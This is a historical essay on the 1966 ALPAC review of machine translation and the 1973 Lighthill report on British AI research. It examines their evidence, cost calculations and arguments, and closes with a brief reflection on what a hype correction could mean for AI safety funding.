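# The ALPAC and Lighthill reviews of AI, their effects on research, and what a hype correction would do to AI safety funding

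## What the two reviews were set up to judge

The ALPAC report (1966) and the Lighthill report (1973) were official reviews of two lines of computing research that had delivered less than promised. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed machine translation, the translation of text by computer. The applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed British research on artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do what people do by thinking. Both reviews were unfavourable, and later writers have blamed both for a loss of research money. Agar (2020) notes in *What is science for?* that Lighthill's criticisms are reputed to have been a major cause of an "AI winter", a period in which funding for AI and interest in it shrink. Each review was part of what would now be called a hype correction, a marked fall in what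 funders, investors or the public expect of a technology once they judge its promises inflated.

### A machine to read Russian

The American mathematician Warren Weaver suggested translation by computer in 1947, and his memorandum of July 1949 prompted research at several American institutions. The Cold War gave the American government a reason to fund this work. Officials knew too little about what went on in the Soviet Union, and a computer that translated Russian documents into English would let analysts scan them without learning Russian. In June 1952 the few people then active in the field met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The historian John Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Duncan Harkin of the Department of Defense, who was at the meeting, expected his department, and probably other agencies, to provide funds.

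Léon Dostert, who ran the Institute of Languages and Linguistics at Georgetown University, went to that meeting a sceptic and came away convinced. He had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials and had little patience with theory. He thought the field needed a working experiment, and he persuaded his friend Thomas J. Watson of IBM to collaborate on one. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian entered Russian sentences in Roman letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. Reporters liked one of the translations, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The story made the front page of the *New York Times* the next day.

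The system behind the Georgetown-IBM demonstration had six rules and a dictionary of 250 items, some of them word stems and some endings. Every item carried numerical codes. To apply a rule, the program checked the code on a neighbouring item and, depending on what it found, chose one of at most two English equivalents or reversed the order of two words. For example, the dictionary listed both "coal" and "angle" for the Russian stem *ugl-*. The program printed "angle" if the ending that followed was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

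This was enough for about sixty sentences, most of them about organic chemistry ("Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes"), but little else. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, lists the limitations that Dostert's colleagues later conceded. The program never looked beyond the adjacent item. No sentence was negative, asked a question, or contained a second clause. The team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for the sentences on general topics, which were the ones that impressed the newspapers, so nobody could have extended the program to general text by adding more such entries and codes. The demonstration showed that an operational computer could carry out a translation procedure, which people had previously only worked through on paper or with punched cards. It gave almost no evidence about how hard it would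 be to translate ordinary Russian prose.

Dostert was partly aware of this. He called the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and warned that one could not yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence", so by 1959 at the latest, computers might well be translating in important fields of several languages. He told reporters that about 100 rules would govern 20,000 words. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM promised a special translating computer on a similar timetable.

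The demonstration was partly a bid for money, but Georgetown received no official support until June 1956. News of Soviet work on translation seems to have prompted that first grant, which came through the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of American university science. The Central Intelligence Agency supplied the money. Within months the new team of more than twenty people had abandoned the 1954 coding scheme. In Hutchins's opinion, sponsors in the following years were too generous and asked too few questions.

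### Three agencies ask for advice

By the early 1960s, the Department of Defense, the CIA and the NSF had supported such projects for about a decade. They formed a joint group to coordinate their spending, and the group soon found it needed outside technical advice. In October 1963, the NSF's director, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences on behalf of all three agencies to set up a committee. The committee, ALPAC, first met in April 1964. Its chairman, John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, later wrote of "strongly held but often conflicting opinions" about the promise of machine translation in a letter printed at the front of the committee's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966).

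The committee was small, and its members came from different fields. John B. Carroll of Harvard was a psychologist, and Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology worked on artificial intelligence. Charles Hockett of Cornell, a linguist, resigned in December 1964, and another linguist, Eric Hamp of Chicago, joined two months later. David Hays of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the US Air Force, and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard had both done research on machine translation and had lost faith in its progress, according to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*. So nobody on the committee still had a machine translation project to defend. This probably made the committee somewhat independent and somewhat biased against the field, though it took evidence from several people who were still building systems.

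The standard the committee chose mattered more than its membership. The committee reasoned that an agency could justify paying for this research either because it was intellectually challenging science with a broad bearing on the agency's mission, or because it clearly promised early savings, better performance or help with an operational need. It concluded that the agencies had paid for much of the research on practical grounds, and judged it on those grounds. This turned a question about research into one about how much Russian the government's translation service needed in English, how quickly, of what quality and at what price.

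The committee's definition of machine translation was equally strict. The computer had to turn source text into useful target text with no human translation or editing. Postediting, in which a person corrects the output before anyone uses it, therefore counted as a sign of failure, even if it was a useful way to work. The members treated computational linguistics, the study of language with the help of computers, as a separate science worth funding for its own sake. A reviewer who had asked about commercial uses for rough translations, or about the needs of languages other than Russian, might have reached a different answer.

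### British artificial intelligence around 1970

Artificial intelligence researchers had made larger and broader promises than machine translation researchers. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's American founders, declared that in "much less than 25 years", and so well before 1985, it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He expected researchers to duplicate the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities within the decade. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes both forecasts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a Communications of the ACM article that also covers the field's funding. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world put together, most of it at two universities.

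Britain had no such patron. Its AI research was concentrated at Edinburgh, with another main centre at Sussex and a smaller group at Essex. Donald Michie, who had worked with Alan Turing at the Bletchley Park codebreaking centre during the war, became director of Edinburgh's new Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes how two Cambridge scientists joined him in 1967. They were Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a professor of theoretical chemistry who had become curious about memory, and the psychologist Richard Gregory. Longuet-Higgins wanted programs that would help explain the mind, and he worked on recall, music and the meaning of English sentences. One early product was a typewriter with rudimentary predictive text. Elsewhere in the field, researchers were programming robots to recognise coloured blocks on a table and stack them.

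A sizable grant from the Science Research Council (SRC), the main public funder of British university science, had helped start the Edinburgh department. The Royal Society paid for Longuet-Higgins's professorship from 1968, and the Medical Research Council financed the Bristol laboratory that Gregory joined in 1970. But anyone who wanted to build a programme in AI itself had to seek funding from the SRC, whose Engineering Board treated the subject as part of computer science.

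By the early 1970s the requests were growing. Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers, and Edinburgh's choice was the DEC-10, the machine most researchers in the United States used. People in Michie's department were competing for computer time and quarrelling over who should do the administration, so much that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out. The Council had begun to doubt that the field was delivering the results it had promised.

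The Council already had expert opinion on AI. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) mentions specialist studies and many recommendations on individual grants, all of which passed through the Council's boards and committees. But the applications combined mathematics, engineering and biology, and they had become numerous enough for the Council to want a view of the whole field. Its chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, turned to Lighthill, who worked outside AI but had experience of research across several disciplines. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work on fluids. Agar found in the surviving correspondence that the Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, so he was not wholly independent of the Council even though he came from outside the field.

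ALPAC's inquiry was much larger than Lighthill's. ALPAC heard witnesses, commissioned experiments and took until August 1965 to deliver its findings. Hutchins puts the cost at $59,000. Lighthill spent about two months reading and corresponding, and by Agar's account he charged £491.40 for thirty-nine days. His survey is dated July 1972, and the Council published it the following year with comments by four other scientists, including Michie and Longuet-Higgins.

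In 1972, respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He answered that such forecasts should be compared with the record of earlier ones. That record gave the reviewers an easy case, since Dostert's deadline had passed five years before ALPAC met, and Simon's ten-year forecast about the powers of the brain had expired before Lighthill began. But it would be unfair to attribute these forecasts to everyone in either field. Rival translation groups had disliked the 1954 publicity from the start, and Lighthill thought the published claims about AI went further than most of its researchers had ever expected.

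### Advice and decisions

Neither ALPAC nor Lighthill could cancel a grant. Haworth had asked for a committee "to advise" three agencies, each of which kept its own budget and its own reasons for spending it. Lighthill described his survey as a "highly personal view" that could help Council members, most of them laymen in this subject, before they read the specialist reports and made policy. Advice could lead to action more directly in Britain, because the SRC had commissioned the survey and also awarded the grants. Even there, the survey could reduce a laboratory's funding only if the SRC turned down an application.

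Before publication, the Academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy asked Pierce for a separate statement on computational linguistics, because some feared that agencies reading only the report would go further than Pierce's committee had and stop funding that field too. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the policy committee, forwarded the statement to the NSF but added that his members had not weighed the proposed programme against the Foundation's other commitments. The statement's recommendation to spend money was not binding, and neither was the report's recommendation to save it.

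The reviews could affect research through universities and reputation as well as grants. A university decides which departments to keep and whom to appoint, and it may treat an official verdict as a reason to settle an existing dispute, as Edinburgh did. Damage to a field's reputation can also lead students to choose other subjects or referees to mark down proposals, without any formal decision against the field. Hutchins recalls that for years after 1966, an interest in machine translation was something to keep quiet about.

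The agencies and the SRC asked for outside opinions when they already had doubts, or at least were reluctant to pay, so it is hard to establish what effect the reviews had. If spending fell afterwards, the review may have caused the fall, hastened it, or given the funder a respectable reason for cuts it was going to make anyway.

### The same question about safety research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. It is part of safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI and also includes testing what systems can do, studying how they work inside (interpretability) and monitoring them in use. The concern is as old as the Lighthill report. In 1972 ten researchers met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Powell's *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* describes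 how Michie, Gregory and the American AI pioneer John McCarthy predicted risks from their own research but put off acting on them to an uncertain future. Governments, companies and donors now fund safety research, many of them because they expect AI to become very capable. If that expectation fell, they might cut the funding without having found any fault in the research. Safety researchers depend largely on promises that other people make about AI, unlike machine translation researchers, whom ALPAC judged on promises from their own field.

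## How ALPAC tested the promise of machine translation

The agencies had funded machine translation mainly for practical gain and not as science, so ALPAC spent the first half of its report on the translation business and did not discuss computers until page 19 of 34. It first asked whether the government had a shortage of translations.

### Whether translators were scarce

The committee found that the supply of translators exceeded demand. About 500 people registered with the US Employment Service in Washington wanted translating jobs, but the service had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government office, sent foreign texts to specialists who worked part-time at home. It had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month, and it could have doubled its output immediately. Many American scientists also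 needed little translation. In a sample of 3,000 entries from *Physics Abstracts*, 76 percent of the papers were in English and 14 percent were in Russian. Several studies suggested that scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less.

However, forty-five information centres, most of them in government, had told a committee of the House of Representatives that a lack of translators limited their work. ALPAC wrote to all of them and received 25 replies. Nine clearly confirmed the complaint, but seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts, and only one blamed a lack of qualified people. ALPAC said the agencies had a fiscal problem that computer research would not solve. It had not encountered a single intelligence organisation asking for more money for human translation, and it considered this decisive. Some witnesses added that the analysts would not have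 had time to read more.

The committee even suspected that the government translated too much. Referees for American journals had read translated papers from three Soviet journals and would have accepted 31 percent of the physiology papers and 23 percent of the biophysics papers, but 76 percent of the cancer papers.

All this measured demand at existing prices. Under another programme, the government used foreign currency from sales of surplus crops to pay contractors in Israel, Poland and Yugoslavia to translate scientific work for American agencies. The agencies asked for five times as much as the programme could supply, but ALPAC set the figure aside because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". That is a fair answer to the claim that translators are scarce, but a weaker one to the hope that computers will make translation very cheap, since the new readers would be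 people who ask for a translation only when it costs them almost nothing. The seven centres without authorised posts may have had such readers too.

The committee estimated that the government spent only about $13 million a year on translation, in an industry that employed fewer than 5,000 people, many of them part-time. It was "puzzled" that anyone would spend heavily to mechanise such a small industry.

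### Output that nobody edits

The committee defined machine translation strictly, ruling out postediting, and concluded that nobody had achieved it for general scientific text or was about to. In 1962, after eight years of work, the team at Georgetown tried to produce useful output and had to bring in posteditors. The result took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (FTD) in Ohio ran about 100,000 Russian words through its computer every working day, but people edited the English before anyone received it. Two industry witnesses, J. C. R. Licklider of IBM and Paul Garvin of Bunker-Ramo, said they would not advise their companies to offer a translation service.

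The committee printed extracts from four systems' translations of one Russian article on space biology to show what unedited output looked like. The Russian term for guinea pigs literally means "little sea pigs". One system printed "maritime piglets" and another printed "sea SVINKI", leaving the second word untranslated. The Air Force's system translated the term correctly but printed "cages of different fabrics" elsewhere, because the Russian words for "cell" and "tissue" also mean "cage" and "fabric". Bunker-Ramo's system left many choices to the reader, for example by printing "on/in/at/to" for a single Russian preposition. A specialist could slowly work out most of what these translations meant.

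The definition was a fair test of what the field had promised. The field's practical goal, according to the committee, had been English "ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist", and no system came near that. But the definition was an odd test of usefulness, because it counted the FTD's daily 100,000 words as evidence that machine translation did not exist.

The committee did not rule out fully automatic translation. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Pierce that unedited output was not yet useful, but that he was convinced fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. He had written that the work had hit a "semantic barrier", because a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately, and nobody knew how soon that could happen. The committee agreed that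 researchers should continue "in the name of science", but it did not accept a foreseeable improvement in practical translation as a reason to fund them.

### Thirty-six raters and a stopwatch

Neither the committee nor the agencies had a reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so Carroll, the committee's psychologist, set out to devise one. He used six English translations of a Russian book on cybernetics, *Mashina i Mysl'* ("Machine and Thought"), three by people and three by computers. He drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, 144 in all. He made six sets of the 144 sentences and rotated the translations among them so that no rater saw two versions of the same sentence. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates with a good background in science and no Russian each rated one set, as did 18 people who read scientific Russian well.

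A rater first scored each sentence for intelligibility on a nine-point scale and timed himself with a stopwatch. A sentence scored 9 reads like ordinary text. At 5, the reader gets the general idea "only after considerable study", and at 1 no amount of study helps. The rater then read the Russian original or, if he was a student, a careful English translation of it, and scored how much it added to what he had understood from the sentence. This second scale also ran up to 9, and a high score meant that the translation had lost or distorted something.

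Carroll needed the second scale because a clear sentence can be wrong. One human translator wrote, "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton." The Russian original meant that by no means every machine can be called an automaton. The students rated the translator's sentence 8.33 for intelligibility, then rated the correct version 5.67 for how much it added to that translation.

The students gave the three human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the three machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. The highest-scoring translation was a published one, presumably done with care, and the second was one that a translator had dictated at speed. Each human translation scored significantly higher than each machine translation, and the second scale put the six in almost the same order. However, a few of the computers' sentences were as good as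 the translators'.

This careful experiment settled the question of quality for these six translations. The machine-translated sentences also took about twice as long to read and rate as the human ones, and the committee used that ratio to work out what machine translation would cost a government office.

The raters read single sentences, shuffled and out of context, and scored them as they went. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) explains that he removed the context deliberately, because each sentence of a translation should convey at least its core meaning on its own. That makes sense for grading translations, but an analyst reading a whole report has the context the raters lacked.

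### Readers with whole passages

An earlier test at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where Pierce worked, had shown how much context affected ratings of machine translation. Pfafflin (1965), in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, asked engineers whether machine-translated sentences were clear. They called 68 percent clear when reading them in their paragraphs and 49 percent when reading them singly in random order. When she mixed in human translations, the figure fell to 39 percent. Carroll's raters worked under conditions like those of this last test.

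Pfafflin also timed 64 engineers as they read passages from a Russian journal of electrical engineering and answered questions about them. They spent an average of 4.6 minutes on a machine-translated passage and 3.7 on a human-translated one. The gap shrank with practice, and by the fourth passage of each kind the averages were 3.8 and 3.5 minutes. When the engineers had to rely on memory, they answered fewer questions correctly from the machine translations. In a second test, a different group could look back at the text, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The machine translations in these tests were slightly better than raw output, because someone had replaced the few untranslated Russian words and corrected misprints.

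Carroll knew of this work but objected that her method required a new set of questions for every translation, and that some sets would be harder than others. That is a good reason not to use her method as a standard measure of quality, but it does not affect her reading-time results.

The committee reported early results from a third study, which the American Institutes for Research had carried out for the Air Force (p. 20). In physics, readers of raw machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their "comprehension level" was 29 percent lower. *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents* (Orr and Small 1967) gives the full account. Orr and Small gave 120 physics graduate students complete journal articles, with questions between the pages and no time limit. The students answered 83.6 percent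 of the questions correctly from the human translations and 75.6 percent from raw output.

Orr and Small's 29 percent figure is the drop in correct answers per ten minutes, from 7.47 to 5.30, so it already includes the losses in both accuracy and speed. The physicists understood most of what they read, but it took them longer. Accuracy fell more in the other two subjects, by about 16 percent in the earth sciences and 17 percent in electrical engineering. However, the human translations were better than what an agency would ordinarily buy, because independent readers of Russian had checked and corrected them. In their published paper, Orr and Small called the raw machine output "surprisingly good" and thought that practice in reading it might replace some of the postediting.

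### What a slow reader costs

Reading time mattered to the committee because the government paid the readers as well as the translators. In an appendix on costs, it wrote the saving from unedited machine output as an equation:

S = CH − CM − WN(TM − TH)

Here S is the saving in dollars per 1,000 words, and CH and CM are the costs of human and machine translation per 1,000 words. W is the cost of an hour of a reader's time, N is the number of readers, and TH and TM are the hours each reader needs for 1,000 words of human and machine translation. The agency saves money once, when it produces the translation, and loses some of that saving each time someone reads it.

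For human translation the committee used the price that JPRS charged, $16 per 1,000 English words. A thousand Russian words make about 1,350 English ones, so CH came to $21.60. Raw machine output cost $7.63, more than half of it for typing the Russian into the system. The committee put a reader's time at $10 an hour. Consultants from Arthur D. Little had found that people read good English at about 200 words a minute, or 0.08 hours per 1,000 words, and the committee doubled this to 0.16 for machine output on the strength of Carroll's experiment. The equation becomes:

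S = 21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80N

With one reader, the agency saves $13.17 per 1,000 words. With 17 readers it still saves 37 cents, and with 18 it loses 43 cents.

One agency had told the committee that about 90 percent of its translations were from the open literature, and that it usually made 175 copies of each of these. With 175 readers, the loss is $126.03 per 1,000 words (the committee printed $127.03, an arithmetic error). For an imaginary agency that used 11 million Russian words a year, the committee put the annual loss at $1,257,597.

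The result depends heavily on the doubled reading time. Suppose the committee had used the 21 percent slowdown from its own page 20. If "21 percent slower" means that readers needed 21 percent more time, TM is 0.0968 and the break-even point moves from between 17 and 18 readers to about 83. If it means that they read 21 percent fewer words a minute, TM is about 0.101 and the break-even point is about 66. The times that Orr and Small later published support the second reading: the physicists needed 27 percent more time. The same calculation with each set of measured times gives the following:

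| Reading times from | Extra time for machine output | Break-even number of readers |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll, single sentences | about 100 percent | between 17 and 18 |
| Orr and Small, physics articles | 27 percent | about 64 |
| Pfafflin, average of four passages | 24 percent | about 72 |
| Pfafflin, fourth passage only | 9 percent | about 204 |

If 175 people really read every document, human translation still costs less in the first three rows, though using the physicists' times reduces the extra cost of machine translation from $126 to about $24 per 1,000 words. Machine translation would cost less in the last row, but that result depends on a single passage and on output that someone had tidied.

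However, some of the 175 recipients may not have read their copies. The committee worried about this and recommended research on how people used translations "to guard against production of translations that are never read". Based on the physicists' times, raw output would be cheaper if fewer than about 64 of the 175 recipients, a little over a third, read their copy.

The committee also made two smaller errors. It derived its $10 from a salary of $12,000 over 220 working days, which it took to be $60 a day instead of $54.55. It also counted costs per 1,000 Russian words but reading time per 1,000 English words. These errors partly offset each other, and correcting both lowers the break-even point to about 14 readers with Carroll's ratio and about 52 with the physicists' times.

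The equation also leaves out the cost of misunderstanding a text, which would count against the machine. The committee compared raw output with JPRS, the cheapest human service for which it had firm prices. It rightly presented its estimates "with diffidence" and asked for better ones. Its figures showed that whether unedited output would waste money depended on how many people read each translation and how quickly they got used to the style, and the committee knew neither.

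### Postediting and a contest between translations

The committee had a stronger case against edited output. It estimated that the same imaginary agency would pay about $400,000 a year for postedited machine translation, compared with about $440,000 for its own translators, $350,000 for outside contractors and $240,000 for JPRS. An average document spent 109 days in the FTD's system, while JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days. Better translating programs alone would not have removed much of that delay or cost. Putting figures and equations back into the finished text took 40 percent of the FTD's spending, and posteditors took another 31 percent.

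To see whether postediting saved effort, the committee asked 23 translators to translate one excerpt from *Mashina i Mysl'* and postedit a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks, but the four fastest translators produced 34 percent less when they postedited, and the four slowest produced 37 percent more. Eight found postediting harder than translating, eight found it easier, and most of the rest saw no difference. Hutchins complains that the committee stressed the negative side of an inconclusive result. In the body of the report, the committee quoted at length a translator who had spent as much time editing as he would have spent translating, and who compared the machine's English to pidgin.

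The committee then compared the quality of the FTD's translations with that of JPRS's. It sent five from each to six science editors and the owner of a translation agency, who ranked all ten as scientific writing. The JPRS texts scored higher, with 2,350 points to 1,500. In its main text, the committee reported that the editors had judged the JPRS translations better, and wondered why the Air Force paid more for its own than "superior and prompter" ones would cost.

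This was the weakest of its experiments. One of the five FTD texts was an unedited rough draft by a human translator, and six of the seven judges put it last. Each of the ten texts also came from a different original. The FTD's were mostly on technical physics, while the JPRS group included pieces on Soviet farming and the building industry, so the judges were partly ranking the Russian authors. Carroll applied a standard rank test to the totals and found that a gap of this size would arise by chance with a probability of between 0.096 and 0.15, too high to rule chance out with confidence. The committee printed this result in the appendix but left it out of the main text. The price and the delay were reason enough to prefer JPRS, even without the claim about quality.

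The committee was less demanding with methods it liked. At a West German military translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document for human translators. In the agency's test of four translators, they took 66 percent more time on average without the glossary and made a third fewer errors with it. The committee rated such machine-aided translation "excellent" and estimated that it would cost the imaginary agency $310,000 for its 11 million words, although it had no actual cost figures. The idea was promising, but the evidence for it was no better than the evidence on postediting.

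### The 1954 sentences and the missing users

After the four extracts on space biology, the committee printed some sentences from the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration, such as "They prepare ammonite," and invited readers to notice that the older output was more readable. Hutchins considers this comparison perhaps a major flaw in the committee's method. The 1954 program could handle only the restricted sentences it was built for, while the later systems were translating general text that nobody had prepared for them. The committee also did not mention that two of the four later systems were still experimental prototypes.

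The committee described the 1954 sentences as "simple, or selected, text" and concluded that early successes of this kind had been "deceptively encouraging". The comparison is fair evidence for that conclusion, though it cannot show that the field had gone backwards. The demonstration had persuaded people that machines would soon translate ordinary Russian prose, which had still not happened ten years later.

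Hutchins objects more broadly that the committee considered only translation from Russian and only the needs of American scientists and government agencies. It ignored commerce and industry, though the economy was already becoming more international, and so in his view it reinforced an English-speaking insularity in American research. The committee could have replied that three government agencies had asked for its advice and that they were paying for translation from Russian. But it described its findings as the present state of machine translation, without noting that other buyers might have different needs. A company that needed its manuals translated into several languages, for example, would not be helped by the finding that most physics is in English, or by teaching its staff to read Russian.

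The committee also missed some users. It knew of two attempts to give analysts raw output, both unsatisfactory. But scientists at the research centre of Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, were choosing to request machine translations. *Experimental Machine Translations* (1967) puts the rate at about one article a week over three years, which is a very small demand.

### The recommendations and the letter in front of them

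The committee's recommendations, on page 34, covered two areas. The first was computational linguistics. The committee wanted the agencies to support studies of parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence), sentence generation, meaning and statistics, "including experiments in translation, with machine aids or without". It said the agencies should fund this work as science, regardless of what it would contribute to practical translation, and have people who understood modern linguistics judge the proposals.

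ALPAC put linguistics first because it considered the effect on linguistics by far the most important result of the work on machine translation. A decade earlier, most linguists had believed that ordinary sentences have only one possible grammatical structure. Then researchers ran such sentences through parsing programs, with grammars that everyone thought reasonable, and the programs produced several structures for each.

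The second set of recommendations had nine items, all on improving translation. The committee asked for practical ways to evaluate translations, comparisons of the cost and quality of different sources of translation, and ways to speed up human translators. It wanted studies of where delays arose and whether anyone read the translations. It also wanted the agencies to compare different kinds of machine aid, adapt existing editing and printing machinery, and produce better reference works, partly from glossaries that researchers had compiled for machine translation. It could not judge how much the work should cost, but thought the agencies should spend the money "hardheadedly" on realistic, short-range goals.

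In his 1996 summary, Hutchins lists only the nine items as the final recommendations and concludes that they failed to support any kind of language processing by computer. Leaving out the rest makes the committee look more hostile than it was. Under the first heading, a linguist could still apply for money to experiment with machine translation, as long as nobody expected a product. Page 34 also contains no explicit instruction to the agencies to cut their spending on machine translation, although the earlier chapters leave little doubt that the committee thought they should.

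Harvey Brooks also read the National Academy of Sciences report as recommending cuts. His covering letter of 27 July 1966, printed at the front, refers to a "recommended reduction" in support for short-term work on translation. To keep the cuts from spreading to computational linguistics, he passed on Pierce's separate statement, which named the National Science Foundation as the most reasonable source of money and suggested an amount.

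Pierce argued for large projects. Small experiments and miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past", he wrote, and researchers could tackle the real problems only with big grammars, big dictionaries and a great deal of text. He estimated that this work would cost $600,000 or $700,000 a year at one institution and that four or five centres would be justified, for a total of $2.5 to $3 million a year. That was more than the average of about $2 million a year that the agencies had spent on machine translation over the previous decade. Pierce's figure excluded work on immediate practical applications, and neither his letter nor the report gave officials a sum for translation.

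## How Lighthill judged artificial intelligence in Britain

ALPAC had measured the output of translation programs and worked out what it cost to read. Lighthill made no measurements or cost estimates, and he discussed only one piece of AI research, a doctoral thesis, at any length. He asked instead whether artificial intelligence was one subject or several, and whether anyone had good reasons for the work that connected the other parts. He wrote no summary because he thought a report like his would be valuable only to people who read all of it.

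### Two subjects and a bridge

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines at specific tasks, such as reading print, translating, assembling products or working out the structure of a chemical compound. Category C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, aimed to explain how brains work. Its researchers built computer models of part of the brain, or of an ability such as memory, and compared them with experimental data. Category B lay between the two, and its letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". He used "robot" for any automatic device, with or without a body, that mimicked some human abilities without doing anybody's job, so a chess program counted as one.

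His argument ran as follows:

1. Automation and research on the nervous system have clear aims, but different ones. An engineer can make a machine recognise shapes without knowing how the eye and brain do it.
2. Each has closer ties with its neighbours than with the other. Automation belongs with control engineering and computer science, and brain modelling belongs with psychology and neurobiology.
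3. AI is therefore a single field only if category B joins the two.
4. The main justification for category B is what it contributes to the other two.
5. After twenty-five years, category B has failed to make the connection, and its progress has been the most disappointing of all.

Lighthill concluded that category B, the work meant to bridge automation and brain modelling, was not succeeding. He did not tell the Council to stop paying for it, and he said he was offering general considerations and no costed recommendations. But if he was right, a research council had no reason to fund AI as such. It could judge automation projects against other engineering and brain models against other biology, and turn down most of what remained.

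Lighthill's argument depends above all on the claim that category B has no purpose of its own. He barely defended it, and took it from the way researchers often justified their robots, as helping both automation and brain science. Nearly all his critics attacked this claim.

Agar found that Michie, one of those critics, had drawn the subject as a dumbbell in a study of British computing research that the same Council published in 1965. Automation and advanced computer science formed one end, and research on the nervous system formed the other. Michie labelled the bar between them a bridge and put a question mark on it. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his scheme from this drawing, directly or indirectly. However, Michie had placed machine intelligence inside the automation end, close to the bridge, so its place in the subject did not depend on a link between the two ends.

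Lighthill also speculated that men might build robots to make up for being unable to give birth, since most robots played games, solved puzzles and stacked bricks in something like a child's world. He called the hypothesis highly uncertain. Stuart Sutherland, the Sussex professor of experimental psychology whom the Council asked for a reply, pointed out that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

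### Ten choices at every step

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments: researchers had not recognised how fast the number of possibilities a program must search grows as the problem gets larger, an effect known as the combinatorial explosion.

Suppose a program is looking for a series of moves that solves a puzzle, and it has ten choices at every step. There are 100 possible two-step sequences and a million six-step ones. With n choices at each step, a program that looks r steps ahead has nʳ sequences to check. The table shows how long it takes to check them all on a computer that checks a million sequences a second, and on one 1,000 times faster.

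| Steps ahead | Sequences to check | Time at a million a second | Time on a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| 9 | 1 billion | about 17 minutes | 1 second |
| 12 | 1 trillion | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | about 32 years | about 12 days |

The faster machine gains three steps, however long it runs. In chess, where a player typically has about 30 legal moves, it would gain only two.

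A program does much better if it can ignore most of the choices. If a rule of thumb cut the ten choices to the three most promising, the slower machine could look twelve steps ahead in about half a second, because 3¹² is only 531,441. Without the rule, a machine would have to be a million times faster to look that far ahead in a second. AI researchers call such rules heuristics. They usually give sensible results but can fail. Roger Needham of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, another of the Council's commentators, gave the everyday example of going first to London to get from Cambridge to Edinburgh.

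Lighthill accepted that only heuristics worked, but he counted this against AI because people supplied the heuristics. He argued that when a program did well, its intelligence was human and the computer contributed speed and reliability. He doubted that anyone could extend such programs from a small problem to a large body of knowledge.

Sutherland replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that the purpose of category B was to find out how to express human knowledge so that a program could use it. He admitted that nobody could yet make a program devise its own heuristics. Needham thought the real question was whether any general principles governed heuristics, whatever the subject. He knew of one, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael about searching for the shortest route through a network. A search guided by estimates of the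 remaining distance is sure to find the shortest route if those estimates are never too high. Needham did not expect many more such discoveries.

The arithmetic is correct, and it rules out blind search on any large problem. But it does not show that a person has to supply the rule for cutting ten choices to three. Lighthill had good evidence that people had always supplied such rules until then, and he treated that as a reason to expect no change for decades.

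### Against the engineers

Lighthill judged automation research by comparing it with what industry had achieved over the same years using conventional methods. Smith's Aviation had used classical control technology to build an automatic landing system that landed large aircraft better than pilots did. The Air Registration Board had certified the system after requiring convincing evidence that its failure rate was below one in ten million. Another British firm was selling a machine that used ordinary programming to measure metal grains or blood cells on microscope slides without human help.

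He found nothing comparable in AI. Programs could read print and typescript, though this had proved surprisingly difficult, but he wrote that handwriting "appears completely out of reach". Programs that learned to recognise speech from a growing number of speakers could handle only tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. He thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". For machine translation he relied on ALPAC, adding that nothing since 1966 had cast doubt on its conclusion. He did not mention how narrow that inquiry had been, so ALPAC's verdict on unedited translation from Russian for American government readers became evidence about machine translation in general and part of the case against AI.

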